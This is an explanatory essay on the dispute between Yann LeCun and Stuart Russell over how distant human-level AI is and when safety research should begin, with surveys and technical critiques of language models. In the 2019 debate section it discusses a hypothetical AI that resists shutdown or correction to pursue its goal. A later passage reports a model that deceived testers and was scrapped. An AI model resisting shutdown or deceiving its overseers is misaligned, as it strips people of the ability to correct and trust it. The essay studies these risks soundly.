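# LeCun and Russell on how far off human-level AI is, and when safety work should begin

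## The question, the two researchers and the terms

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell disagree about when work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) should begin. LeCun thinks that nobody yet has a design for a machine as intelligent as a person, so debating the dangers of such a machine is premature. Russell also thinks that major ideas are missing, but he concludes that safety work has to start before anyone finds them. Safety work here means research and rules intended to keep advanced AI from causing severe harm, including people losing control of it.

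### The two researchers

LeCun, born near Paris in 1960, is one of the founders of deep learning, the family of methods behind nearly all current AI. From 1988 he worked at Bell Labs, where he developed convolutional neural networks, which learn to recognise images. He applied them to handwriting and helped build a cheque-reading system that companies widely adopted. He joined New York University in 2003 and became head of AI research at Facebook, now Meta, in 2013. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning.

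He left Meta in November 2025 and co-founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs) in Paris, where he is executive chairman. Investors put $1.03 billion into the company in March 2026. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left because he considers large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, a dead end. AMI Labs works on world models, which are learned components that predict how a situation will change after a given action. The headline of Forlini (2026) gives his current view of the gravest danger that people attribute to AI: *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

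Russell was born in Portsmouth in 1962. He studied physics at Oxford, took his doctorate at Stanford and then joined the University of California, Berkeley, where he is a professor. With Peter Norvig he wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook, which more than 1,500 universities use. His research includes inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what someone wants from how they behave. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, and his 2019 book *Human Compatible* sets out his case on safety for general readers. In 2023 he signed an open letter that asked AI labs to pause training their most powerful systems for six months.

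Both men have a stake in the answer. LeCun's company depends on language models falling short of human-level AI, and Russell runs a research programme on a problem that LeCun thinks nobody can usefully debate yet.

### Neural networks, language models and scaling

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The output goes to the next layer of units. Most of the parameters are weights, and a large model has many billions of them.

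The weights start out random, so the output is useless. The training program feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, works backwards through the layers to find which way each weight should move to reduce that error, and moves each one slightly. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The objective is the quantity that training reduces or increases, in this case the error.

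A large language model is trained to predict the next token, a piece of text about a word or part of a word long. Researchers call this self-supervised learning, because the text itself supplies the right answer and nobody has to label the examples. The network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To write a reply, the program picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

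In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun tells James Manyika, a Google executive, that he had advocated self-supervised learning for years but did not expect its main success to come with text. He had spent at least a decade trying to get the same kind of prediction to work on video. He says text is easy because the number of possible next words is finite, so a program can give each one a probability. Nobody knows how to do that for all the possible next frames of a video. His proposal, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts abstract representations instead of pixels or words.

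After this first stage, developers train the model further so that it follows instructions. Experts write sample answers for it to imitate. People also rate the model's own answers, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make highly rated answers more likely. A reasoning model is also trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. This training suits mathematics and programming because a computer can often check a proof or run a program without human judgment. Some systems also generate many candidate lines of reasoning and use a second network to score them and pick the best. LeCun accepts that this is a form of search, though "a very primitive form", and thinks a machine should search among abstract representations rather than strings of words.

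Scaling means improving a model with more computation, data and parameters while keeping its basic design. If scaling alone can produce human-level AI, the design already exists and reaching it takes only engineering and money. LeCun says many people in the field believe scaling is enough, but he does not. *AMI not AGI?*, a 2025 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, transcribes him saying "This is just not going to happen" about the idea that bigger language models will reach human-level AI.

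### What counts as human-level AI

Human-level AI, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that a person can. "Roughly", "intellectual" and "a person" are all open to interpretation, and researchers who interpret them differently reach opposite conclusions about the same machines.

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in the journal *Nature*, that human-level AI is already here. Their test is fairly loose. Erika Johnson describes their reasoning in an article for the University of California. They ask for breadth across several domains and real strength within them, as one would of an individual person, but not for perfection, a body or mastery of every subject. They sort their evidence into rising tiers. The lowest is ordinary literacy and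 conversation, the next is gold-medal performance in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They judge that the leading language models have passed all but the highest tier, which few humans reach.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues set a different test in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). A machine must match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They borrow from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities, which divides human cognition into components such as reading and writing, speed, and memory. They test an AI system on each component separately, which exposes gaps that an average over many subjects can hide. They found that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 were narrower overall than an educated adult but far better at some tasks.

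In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about a much stricter test for AGI, and the results appear in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. To pass, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the date was 2050. So one group of scholars puts the arrival of AGI in the past and another puts it a quarter of a century ahead, and much of that gap comes from the wording of the test.

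Smaller changes of wording matter too. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, cites survey results in which the median date was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 for full automation of labour, although the two milestones sound almost alike. Aguilera Briones also used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test, under several families of definition, the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on performance. It did not hold under those based on psychometric profiles or on how efficiently a system learns new skills, and the result was unclear under the economic ones. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exercise is best read as an illustration.

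LeCun objects to the term AGI because of the word "general". "I hate that term," he told an audience at Columbia University, according to Currin (2024), in *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*. He argues that evolution fitted humans for a narrow set of tasks, and that they feel general only because they cannot see what they are bad at. He likes to point out that a $30 gadget can beat a person at chess.

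Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, develop the complaint into a full argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They require a definition of the field's goal to be feasible, consistent and measurable. A machine that can do literally anything is not feasible, they say, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no single learning method works best on every problem. A machine that can do anything humans can do is feasible, but calling it general is inconsistent if humans are specialised. Whether a machine outperforms people at most economically valuable work is hard to measure, because the list of tasks never stops growing. They would aim instead for a machine that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also do useful things that people cannot. They would measure it by how fast it learns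 a new task.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

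The dispute over the term AGI is mostly about the label. LeCun says that what people really mean by AGI is human-level AI, and that there is "no question in my mind" that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. Using the term "human-level AI" avoids the argument about the word "general", but people still disagree about how to measure it. Someone who counts completed work will be impressed by a model that passes the bar exam. LeCun gives more weight to learning and to the physical world, and by that standard the same models look much further from human level. His favourite comparison is the 17-year-old who learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice.

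### Design and blueprint

A blueprint for human-level AI would be a known architecture (an arrangement of parts) and a known training method that together could credibly produce human-level AI, even if nobody has built it yet. A diagram of components does not qualify if nobody knows how to train them, and neither does a training method that works well today if there is no good reason to expect it to reach human level.

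The word "blueprint" does not seem to be LeCun's own. A journalist writing for VentureBeat, a technology news site, used it to describe his 2022 position paper on autonomous machines. LeCun talks about a "design". In a 2019 online exchange with Russell and others, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he said the debate was idle without "a hint of a beginning of a design". In a later exchange on Twitter he asked for "a semi credible design".

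A hint of a beginning is very little to ask for, and much less than a blueprint. A reader could fairly say that LeCun's own 2022 paper supplies the hint, but LeCun does not seem to regard it as a blueprint, since he told Manyika in 2026 that the field still needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs". Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), which introduced his ideas to the public, likewise described researchers as "still very far" from machines that think and learn as well as people.

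### The argument in three steps

The case for waiting runs as follows:

1. Nobody has a design for human-level AI.
2. Therefore human-level AI is distant.
3. Therefore safety work should wait.

This is a reconstruction, since LeCun often goes straight from the lack of a design to the conclusion that the debate is premature. He still thinks safety matters. In the talk transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, he asks for systems that are "controllable and safe by design", which suggests that he expects engineers to handle safety as they build the machine.

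A person can accept that the design is missing without accepting that human-level AI is far off or that safety work can wait. To conclude that it is far off, one must also assume that missing ideas are slow to arrive. To conclude that safety work can wait, one must further assume either that safety researchers can do nothing useful without a design or that they can finish quickly once they have one. Russell agrees that ideas are missing and still wants the work to begin. In the 2019 exchange, Bengio moved closer to LeCun's position by agreeing that such machines were not imminent, but he still wrote that "it is not too early to start thinking about these issues". Chen and colleagues would reject the first premise, because by their test human-level AI already exists.

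Whether it is safe to wait for a design depends on two lengths of time. One is the lead time, the years that safety work needs before anyone can rely on its results. The other is the design-to-danger interval, the years between recognising a workable design and having a system that could do severe harm. If the lead time is ten years and the interval is four, researchers who start on the day the design appears will finish six years too late, whether it appears in 2030 or in 2070. A distant date does allow some delay. If a design is D years away, the interval is I years and the lead time is L years, safety work must begin within D + I − L years. With a design 30 years off and the same lead time and interval, researchers could wait 24 years, but they would still have to start six years before there was a design to study.

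## What LeCun and Russell have said, from 2019 to 2026

### The exchange of October 2019

In October 2019 LeCun posted a link on Facebook to "Don't Fear the Terminator", a short opinion piece that he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had just published in *Scientific American*. They argued that people overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They wrote that intelligence does not produce that drive any more than horns do. Russell and several other researchers soon joined the discussion in the comments, which are preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

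A commenter named Elliot Olds told LeCun that he had never answered the main worry. A machine needs no urge to dominate, Olds said, because staying switched on and gaining power help with almost any goal. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence. Russell backed Olds with a thought experiment about a robot that wants only to fetch coffee, and called the point "a simple mathematical observation". Bengio asked LeCun for his response, and LeCun gave five:

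1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to protect itself, and its owner can turn it off.
2. Only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards in it.
3. Only incompetent builders would leave themselves no way to add new terms to the objective when the machine misbehaves. People already shape one another's objectives through education and law.
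4. Physics limits even the most intelligent machine, and its size and needs leave it open to attack. A virus has far less intelligence than a person and can still kill one.
5. A second machine built only to neutralise the rogue one would win, given similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones.

LeCun compared Russell's worry to a warning that cars without brakes will kill people. He said the warning was true, but nobody would be stupid enough to leave out the brakes. The AI researcher Francesca Rossi similarly asked why anyone would build machines that do not share human values. Russell replied, "That's what we are doing, all the time." The usual method in AI is to fix an objective in advance and build a machine that pursues it, and he thought designers regularly choose the wrong objective.

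LeCun then said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell said this supported his point, because the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun replied that this was unremarkable, since people correct bad side effects as they emerge. They agreed on the facts but disagreed about whether people would still make corrections in time with a much more capable machine.

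Bengio, summarising the argument, thought the main question was whether people can close the gap between what a machine pursues and what they want from it. He suggested that LeCun and Zador would settle for a 99.9 percent chance of success, but that Russell would not accept the remaining risk. Russell's later statements support this. In December 2025 he told Whitworth, in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, that an acceptable chance of human extinction would lie between one in 100 million and one in a billion. If failure meant extinction, a 99.9 percent chance of success would leave a risk 100,000 to a million times too high for him. Someone with so little tolerance for risk can want safety work to start early even if he expects human-level AI to be far off.

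LeCun made his demand for "a hint of a beginning of a design" in his reply to the summary. Without that hint and a visible path to autonomous machines, he wrote, "we are arguing about the sex of angels", an old expression for a pointless dispute that nobody can settle. By that standard, his own five replies were also premature, because they explain how people would control a machine that nobody had designed. Bengio thought it was not too early to start safety work, and answered that researchers still had a great deal to learn about giving machines moral objectives.

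Later in the thread, Russell addressed the missing design. He wrote that his concern applied to any system that optimises a fixed, known objective, which covered nearly all the AI of the day. People could see that the result would be a problem without knowing how a future system would pursue its objective more successfully. LeCun replied that essentially no existing AI system was autonomous. Developers trained a system in advance to optimise an objective, and it then did its task without regard to that objective, so it could not stray from what it had learned. Machines that invented new strategies existed in games and simple simulations, he said, but they learned too slowly for the real world.

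Towards the end, LeCun suggested he and Russell might agree that nobody can predict every consequence of a set of incentives, so people must be able to change a machine's objective and must do so when harm appears. He thought they disagreed about how likely people are to accidentally build a machine with a bad objective that nobody could change and enough power to threaten humanity. Bengio worried that more capable agents can more easily exploit a flawed objective and do more damage when they do, which leaves little time to react. Nobody in the exchange named a year in which human-level AI might arrive.

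### LeCun on timing

LeCun has long put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe close to zero. In a 2023 post cited by Field (2025) in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, he put it below 1 percent. This estimate is weak evidence of when he expects human-level AI, because he also thinks engineers will make such machines obedient.

In an interview with TIME on 26 January 2024, LeCun said that human-level AI was "not just around the corner". Mark Zuckerberg announced that month that Meta would pursue AGI, and LeCun said that his own laboratory at Meta already had human-level intelligence as its mission. He said researchers would have to build simpler forms of intelligence first. If they could build machines that learn how the world works by watching it, and combine this with planning and perhaps a short-term memory, they might have a path to a machine as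 intelligent as a cat. "And we're still very far from that," he said. He expected human-level AI to come slowly, through a "long, arduous process" of building stronger systems with safety guardrails, and called it preposterous to imagine a giant computer taking over the world minutes after someone switches it on.

Two years later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, LeCun said that training on text alone would never produce human-level intelligence, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*. He was ruling out one method, not human-level AI itself. In the same talk he predicted that systems able to foresee the consequences of their actions would be "the next AI revolution", which suggests he did not consider them a remote prospect. He had also just founded a company to build them.

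Hassabis, speaking at the same meeting, partly agreed with LeCun. He called current systems "nowhere near" human-level AI and thought the field might need one or two more breakthroughs. Yet he put human-level AI five to ten years away, even by a strict test that requires a machine to have every cognitive ability humans have, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. So someone can believe that today's systems lack something essential and still expect human-level AI in the early 2030s.

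In his October 2026 interview with Forlini, LeCun also dismissed that year's incidents with rogue AI agents as preventable. Nam (2026) reports in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* that LeCun, speaking in Seoul on 12 October, complained that no robot could do what a 10-year-old does without training, and that no car could yet drive itself everywhere without human help. He concluded that there is "a huge gap to fill" between systems that understand language and systems that understand the real world.

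Park (2026) also covers the Seoul event in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (in Korean, "Yann LeCun: AI ruling humanity is science fiction"). LeCun opposed calls to slow AI development. He said that today's AI is not smart enough to control humanity, and that AI advances gradually, in many fields at once, so a superhuman machine cannot suddenly appear and take over. He also said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet aircraft.

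LeCun's view of what language models can do has shifted. In 2024 he told TIME that current systems "can't invent new things" and more or less regurgitate their training data. In Seoul he still said that AI mostly reproduces knowledge that humans have accumulated, but he made exceptions for mathematics and software development. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) also reports him acknowledging that AI can prove mathematical theorems. These are large exceptions, since AI researchers spend much of their time writing software. He still thinks AI lacks the essential pieces for dealing with the physical world.

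LeCun has also changed the comparison he uses, from a cat in 2024 to a 10-year-old in 2026. He uses both as illustrations, so the change doesn't necessarily mean he has set a higher standard. A robot that cannot match a child at housework may not match a cat at moving around a house either.

### Russell on timing

Between February and August 2018, the writer Martin Ford interviewed 23 researchers and entrepreneurs, including LeCun and Russell, for *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018). He asked them all for the year by which human-level AI would have a 50 percent chance of existing. Most would answer only anonymously. Ray Kurzweil, who said around 2029, and Rodney Brooks, who said 2200, were the only two to give a year on the record, so the book attributes no year to LeCun or Russell.

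Russell told Ford that many of the conceptual building blocks for human-level AI already existed, some for decades. Logic, for example, had long provided ways to represent knowledge and reason with it, but nobody had worked out how to combine these methods with deep learning. He named two breakthroughs still to come. A machine would have to understand language well enough to read a chemistry textbook and solve real chemistry problems for the right reasons. It would also have to act over long stretches of time, as a person does when building a factory.

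He warned Ford against judging progress by the news. He saw Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, as a demonstration of algorithms that researchers had designed 30 years earlier. The celebrated advances in speech recognition and machine vision also relied on ideas from the late 1980s and early 1990s, including convolutional networks, LeCun's own speciality. This history makes timing harder to judge, because a spectacular result may contain no new idea, and an idea that the field seems to lack may already be in an old paper but need faster computers and more data to work.

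Russell was much less hesitant about what would follow. Once a general machine can read better than a small child, he said, it can read every book ever written, and it "will shoot beyond anything that any human being has ever done". He therefore expects little time between the design of such a machine and the danger it poses, or at least does not count on having much.

When discussing the state of the field, Russell gave a forecast in number of years only for self-driving cars. He said that people would be lucky to have them in five years and that it could well take longer. Ford thought even this was optimistic, and LeCun's complaint in Seoul eight years later suggests that Russell's caution was justified.

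In an undated Gulf News profile, written when speech recognition was a recent success, Russell counted "at least half a dozen significant steps" before superintelligent machines. He also said that this could happen "overnight", and that he knew serious researchers who thought it was only five years away. He evidently took their estimate seriously, and did not think the missing steps guaranteed a long wait.

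In February 2020, a few months after publishing *Human Compatible*, Russell told the Carnegie Council (2020) that humans have a "whole panoply of intellectual tools" that nobody yet knew how to give to machines, and that there was "a lot of work to do". In May 2023, half a year after ChatGPT's release, he said that large language models could move the world one step closer to general-purpose intelligence, CNN (2023) reports. This was a modest claim, given that he had just called for a pause in training the largest models.

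He sounded more sceptical in his December 2025 interview with Whitworth. He doubted that language models would lead to human-level AI, and said they "may have reached pretty much the plateau" because developers had used up the world's high-quality text. He gave the AI investment bubble a 75 percent chance of bursting and hoped a crash might bring "a decade of respite", which researchers could use to redirect the technology towards safe systems. He expected human-level AI to arrive eventually either way.

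He had become more worried, even as his doubts about the leading method grew. Four years earlier he had told Whitworth that the threat did not give him a "visceral fear" and compared his concern to how he felt about climate change. Now, he said, "It feels quite a lot closer." One reason may be the race between companies that he describes in the interview. He says that none of them can leave it, that they have more money behind them than any earlier technology has attracted, and that no regulation is strong enough to restrain them.

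Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026) summarises a podcast Russell recorded before an AI summit in India. Its headline includes the statement that human-level AI is "several major breakthroughs away", though the wording may be the summariser's. The underlying argument is consistent with Russell's other interviews. He rejects the claim that scaling language models will be enough, and the later claim that scaling reasoning models will be. He says AI research is "stuck in a paradigm that is fundamentally impoverished".

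According to the same summary, he expects the bubble to burst unless there are major breakthroughs, which he considers unpredictable. He gave Whitworth a 75 percent chance of it bursting. If only breakthroughs can prevent that, his figure implies at least a 25 percent chance that they will come in time. Most of the investment he has in mind falls between 2026 and 2028, which suggests he would not be astonished by a major advance within a few years. This estimate is rough because it combines two conversations, one of them second-hand, and a breakthrough that rescues investors need not produce human-level AI.

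In October 2026, he said "I think it's about time" in response to OpenAI's decision to scrap a model that had behaved deceptively in tests, The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reports. He was talking about safety and gave no new view on when human-level AI will arrive.

### The statements side by side

| Date | LeCun | Russell | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | | Many building blocks exist; breakthroughs in language and long-term action still to come | *Architects of Intelligence* |
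| October 2019 | No visible path to a design | | *Debate on Instrumental Convergence* |
| February 2020 | | "A lot of work to do" | Carnegie Council |
| May 2023 | | Language models could bring general intelligence one step closer | CNN |
| January 2024 | Very far even from a cat; human level not around the corner | | TIME |
| December 2025 | | Language models may have peaked; human-level AI will come eventually | Whitworth |
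| January 2026 | Never by training on text alone; world models are the next revolution | | Kahn |
| February 2026 | | Several major breakthroughs away | Stellar Moments |
| October 2026 | A huge gap between language and the real world; progress will be gradual | | Nam; Park |

None of these statements contains a date for human-level AI. Both men instead describe how many breakthroughs are still needed, and in 2026 their estimates were almost the same. LeCun told Manyika that the field needed "a few conceptual breakthroughs", and Russell's summariser wrote "several major" ones. These estimates give little sign of which man is alarmed about AI.

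"Near" describes Russell's view poorly. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made a near forecast at Davos when he predicted that AI would do research of Nobel Prize standard in several fields within two years, but Russell thinks the technology Amodei is relying on may have stalled. "Distant" fits what LeCun said in 2024 better than what he said in 2026, though even in 2024 he was describing how much work remained, not how long it would take. Hassabis's forecast of five to ten years would be compatible with nearly everything in either column.

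The two men differ more over how human-level AI will arrive. LeCun expects AI to advance gradually through simpler kinds of intelligence, with safety improving along the way, so that people will foresee a dangerous machine long before anyone can build it. Russell thinks the remaining steps could happen suddenly and that a machine that reaches human level will soon pass it. The arrival of a design gives a usable warning if LeCun is right, but may give almost none if Russell is.

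LeCun's own concessions make it harder to defend the view that AI will advance gradually. In 2024 he expected machines to become as intelligent as cats before they became as intelligent as people. By October 2026 he was describing machines that prove theorems but still cannot do chores a child can do. Progress has therefore not followed the order in which animals became intelligent, and someone waiting for a machine as intelligent as a cat could miss a dangerous ability that appears first in another area. His point about the physical world still holds, because a machine that cannot do kitchen tasks is well short of human level in one important respect.

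### How common each view is

Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning and asked how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. Two-thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were AI safety researchers. Field defined AGI as a system better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, a higher standard than human-level AI.

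Only 27 percent of respondents agreed that existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI, and 42 percent agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about". But 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since 42 and 77 add up to 119, at least 19 percent must have agreed with both of the last two statements. That looks contradictory, though some of them may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI, such as people misusing weaker systems.

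The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many people share Russell's combination of views. Even if everyone who trusted existing methods was also concerned about catastrophe, at least 50 percent of the sample were concerned and did not agree that existing methods are enough. At most 23 percent, the share who did not agree that researchers should be concerned, could hold LeCun's combination of views, that existing methods fall short and catastrophe is no cause for concern. The true figure is probably lower, because some of those people were neutral. "Paradigm" is also a loose word. LeCun's proposed design still trains neural networks, so people who share his outlook could have answered that question either way.

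Safety researchers disagreed most with the statement that AGI is too far away to worry about, averaging 1.86 on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), compared with 3.18 for academics and 2.93 for people in industry. They also had more faith in existing methods, averaging 3.57, compared with 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for people in industry. Russell is unusual among people who share his concern because he doubts the methods that many of them expect to succeed. The safety group had only about ten members, mostly from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

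Field also found that the people least worried about catastrophe tended to know least about the arguments for worrying. Only 21 percent of the sample knew at least a fair amount about instrumental convergence, the main subject of the 2019 exchange. Field suggests that much scepticism may come from unfamiliarity. But the correlations are weak, and the explanation does not apply to LeCun, who wrote in 2019 that he understood the idea and thought it relevant only to "a fantasy world" of brilliant engineers who forget every safeguard.

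Each participant also read one of four short texts, including an essay by Russell on the risks of advanced AI. Readers rated his essay the most convincing, but none of the texts changed opinions by a clear margin.

About 10 percent of the people Field contacted replied, and people interested in AI risk may have been more likely to reply, which would inflate the 77 percent. The demanding definition of AGI probably raised the 42 percent too, since someone could expect a machine as capable as an ordinary professional fairly soon and still think a machine better than the best scientists is a long way off.

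## What each says today's systems lack

LeCun believes that nobody has a design for human-level AI, largely because of technical arguments against large language models. If those arguments fail, the design might already exist. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) collected most of these arguments and declared that autoregressive language models, which write one token after another, "are doomed". Russell shares several of LeCun's objections but attributes the flaws to a different cause.

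### Compounding error

Suppose that each new token has a probability e of taking an answer outside the set of correct answers, and that nothing can bring it back. If the errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

(1 − e)^n

If e = 0.01, or one error in every hundred tokens, an answer of 100 tokens (about 75 words) is correct with probability 0.99^100, or 37 percent. An answer of 1,000 tokens is correct with probability 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. LeCun concluded that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

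The algebra is sound, but the result depends heavily on e. LeCun's slides give no measured value for e in any model. If e is one in 100,000, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 99 percent of the time.

In a 2024 podcast interview, LeCun admits that treating token errors as independent is "a very strong assumption". *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, a blog post, reproduces and checks parts of the interview. The assumption can make the formula's prediction badly wrong. If a model misreads one question in ten, gets one token in ten wrong on those questions and answers the rest perfectly, its average error rate is 0.01 per token. The formula then predicts that about one 1,000-token answer in 23,000 will be correct. But nine in ten are correct, whatever their length, because all the errors fall in answers to misread questions.

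The exponential decline requires the chance of a first mistake to stay above some fixed level at every new token, even when all the earlier tokens are right. It does not require errors to be independent. The chance of a mistake often falls below any such level. For example, a model that has written the first half of a long word will rarely get the second half wrong. If an answer of 1,000 tokens contains only 20 real decisions, each with a 1 percent risk of error, it will be correct about 82 percent of the time.

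The formula also holds only if mistakes are permanent. A model that works in steps can go back and correct a wrong step if it can identify it. The earlier 1,000-token answer with e = 0.01, for example, can be divided into ten blocks of 100, each with a 37 percent chance of being right. If a reliable checker tests every block and the model rewrites the ones that fail, the model needs an average of 2.7 attempts per block and writes about 2,700 tokens in total. If the checker could test only complete answers, the model would have to write about 23 million tokens on average to get one with no errors. With checks along the way, the average number of tokens grows only in proportion to the answer's length.

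Reliable checkers exist for computer programs and formal proofs, which helps explain how AI systems could produce long mathematical proofs in 2026. Nobody has such a checker for a legal opinion or a business plan. A model can review its own work in these cases, but it may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the mistake. LeCun's formula is a reasonable warning about long answers that can't be reliably checked, but it does not prove that language models are doomed.

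He made a stronger argument later in the interview with Fridman. He said developers can train a model on common questions and might cover 80 percent of them. But the set of possible prompts is so large that training can cover only a tiny part of it, and anyone who finds a prompt unlike the training examples can make the model produce nonsense. Because the problem is how few of the possible inputs training covers, neither short answers nor independent checks on each step fully solve it. Some of the best evidence for his argument comes from experiments with the game of Go that Russell helped supervise.

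### A fixed amount of computation per token

A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, so the computation behind an answer is the amount needed to run the network once, multiplied by the number of tokens. The model therefore uses the same amount of computation on an easy question as on an impossible one if the answers are equally long, whereas people think longer about harder questions.

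LeCun explained the alternative with examples from older AI research in *The future of AI is not LLMs* (2024), an interview in Shaastra, a magazine of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. A program that finds the shortest route between two cities searches through possible routes, and a chess program searches a tree of possible moves and replies. Both can take more steps on harder problems, and LeCun considers this kind of search essential to reasoning.

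Russell had already made the same objection to the US Senate. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), he wrote that language models cannot deliberate for long before answering, because they process the input through "a fixed number of circuit layers". He thought this made it hard for them to devise complex plans.

A yes-or-no question is the extreme case. If the answer is a single token, the network runs once, whether someone asks if 7 is prime or if a famous unproved conjecture is true. LeCun used this example in a July 2025 conversation with the journalist Nicholas Thompson, which appears in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025).

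Reasoning models were already in use by then, and they largely avoid the problem. If a model writes 5,000 tokens of working before it writes "yes", the network runs 5,001 times, and each run can build on the earlier ones. The model can also write more for a hard problem than for an easy one, so the computation per answer can vary even though the computation per token is fixed. LeCun's own calculation implies this, since it multiplies the computation for one run by the number of tokens.

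LeCun had foreseen part of this development. He told Fridman that many systems would gain the ability to plan their answers "over the next few years", but that their "blueprint" would be "extremely different" from that of a language model. Systems with much of this ability have since arrived, but most are still language models that predict one token at a time.

LeCun still objects to how reasoning models work. He told Thompson that people do most of their thinking with a mental model of the situation, without writing anything down, except in mathematics and perhaps programming. A reasoning model has to pass much of its thinking through words. Each run of the network produces one token from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, so the token carries at most about 17 bits of information. Later runs can also read some of the intermediate numbers that the network computed for earlier tokens, but a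 result from the last layer can return to the first layer only as a token. This seems a clumsy way to work out how a stack of plates will fall. It makes some kinds of thinking inefficient, but not necessarily impossible.

### What a child sees and what a model reads

LeCun also thinks that text contains too little information about the world. In his 2024 slides he compared the data used to train a large language model with what a four-year-old has seen. He put the training text at 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take someone 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. He estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and that the optic nerves have 2 million fibres, each carrying about 10 bytes a second. That is 20 megabytes a second, which adds up to about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes over those 16,000 hours. He concluded that the child has seen "50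 times more data" than the model.

His multiplication is correct, but the rate for the optic nerves is doubtful. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* cites an estimate of 8.75 megabits a second for each eye, or about 2 megabytes a second for both, which would reduce the child's total to about 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes. That estimate comes from an answer on a question-and-answer website, so it is not strong evidence either.

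LeCun's later versions of the comparison fit the lower rate better. In July 2025 he told Thompson that a four-year-old has taken in "as much information through vision as the biggest LLMs today", according to the Digital Watch transcript, and did not mention a factor of 50. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports a later debate with Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, in which LeCun put the training text at 30 trillion words and the child's visual data at about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly the same amount as the text. The article still gives 20 megabytes a second for the optic nerve, but at that rate 16,000 hours would produce about ten times that total.

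The result depends on which figures one combines:

| Rate of the optic nerves | Child's total by age four | Compared with 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text (2024 slides) | Compared with 10¹⁴ bytes of text (debate with Brown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 megabytes a second | 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes | 58 times as much | 12 times as much |
| 2 megabytes a second | 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes | 6 times as much | About the same |

A deeper problem with the comparison is that a count of bytes measures how much a channel can carry, not how much anyone can learn from it. At 2 megabytes a second, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour receives 7.2 billion bytes, more than a thousand times as many as the text of the Bible. In information theory, a signal carries little information if the receiver could have predicted it, and most of what a child sees is almost identical to what it saw a moment earlier. The blogger suspects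 that the real information content is several orders of magnitude lower than LeCun's figure.

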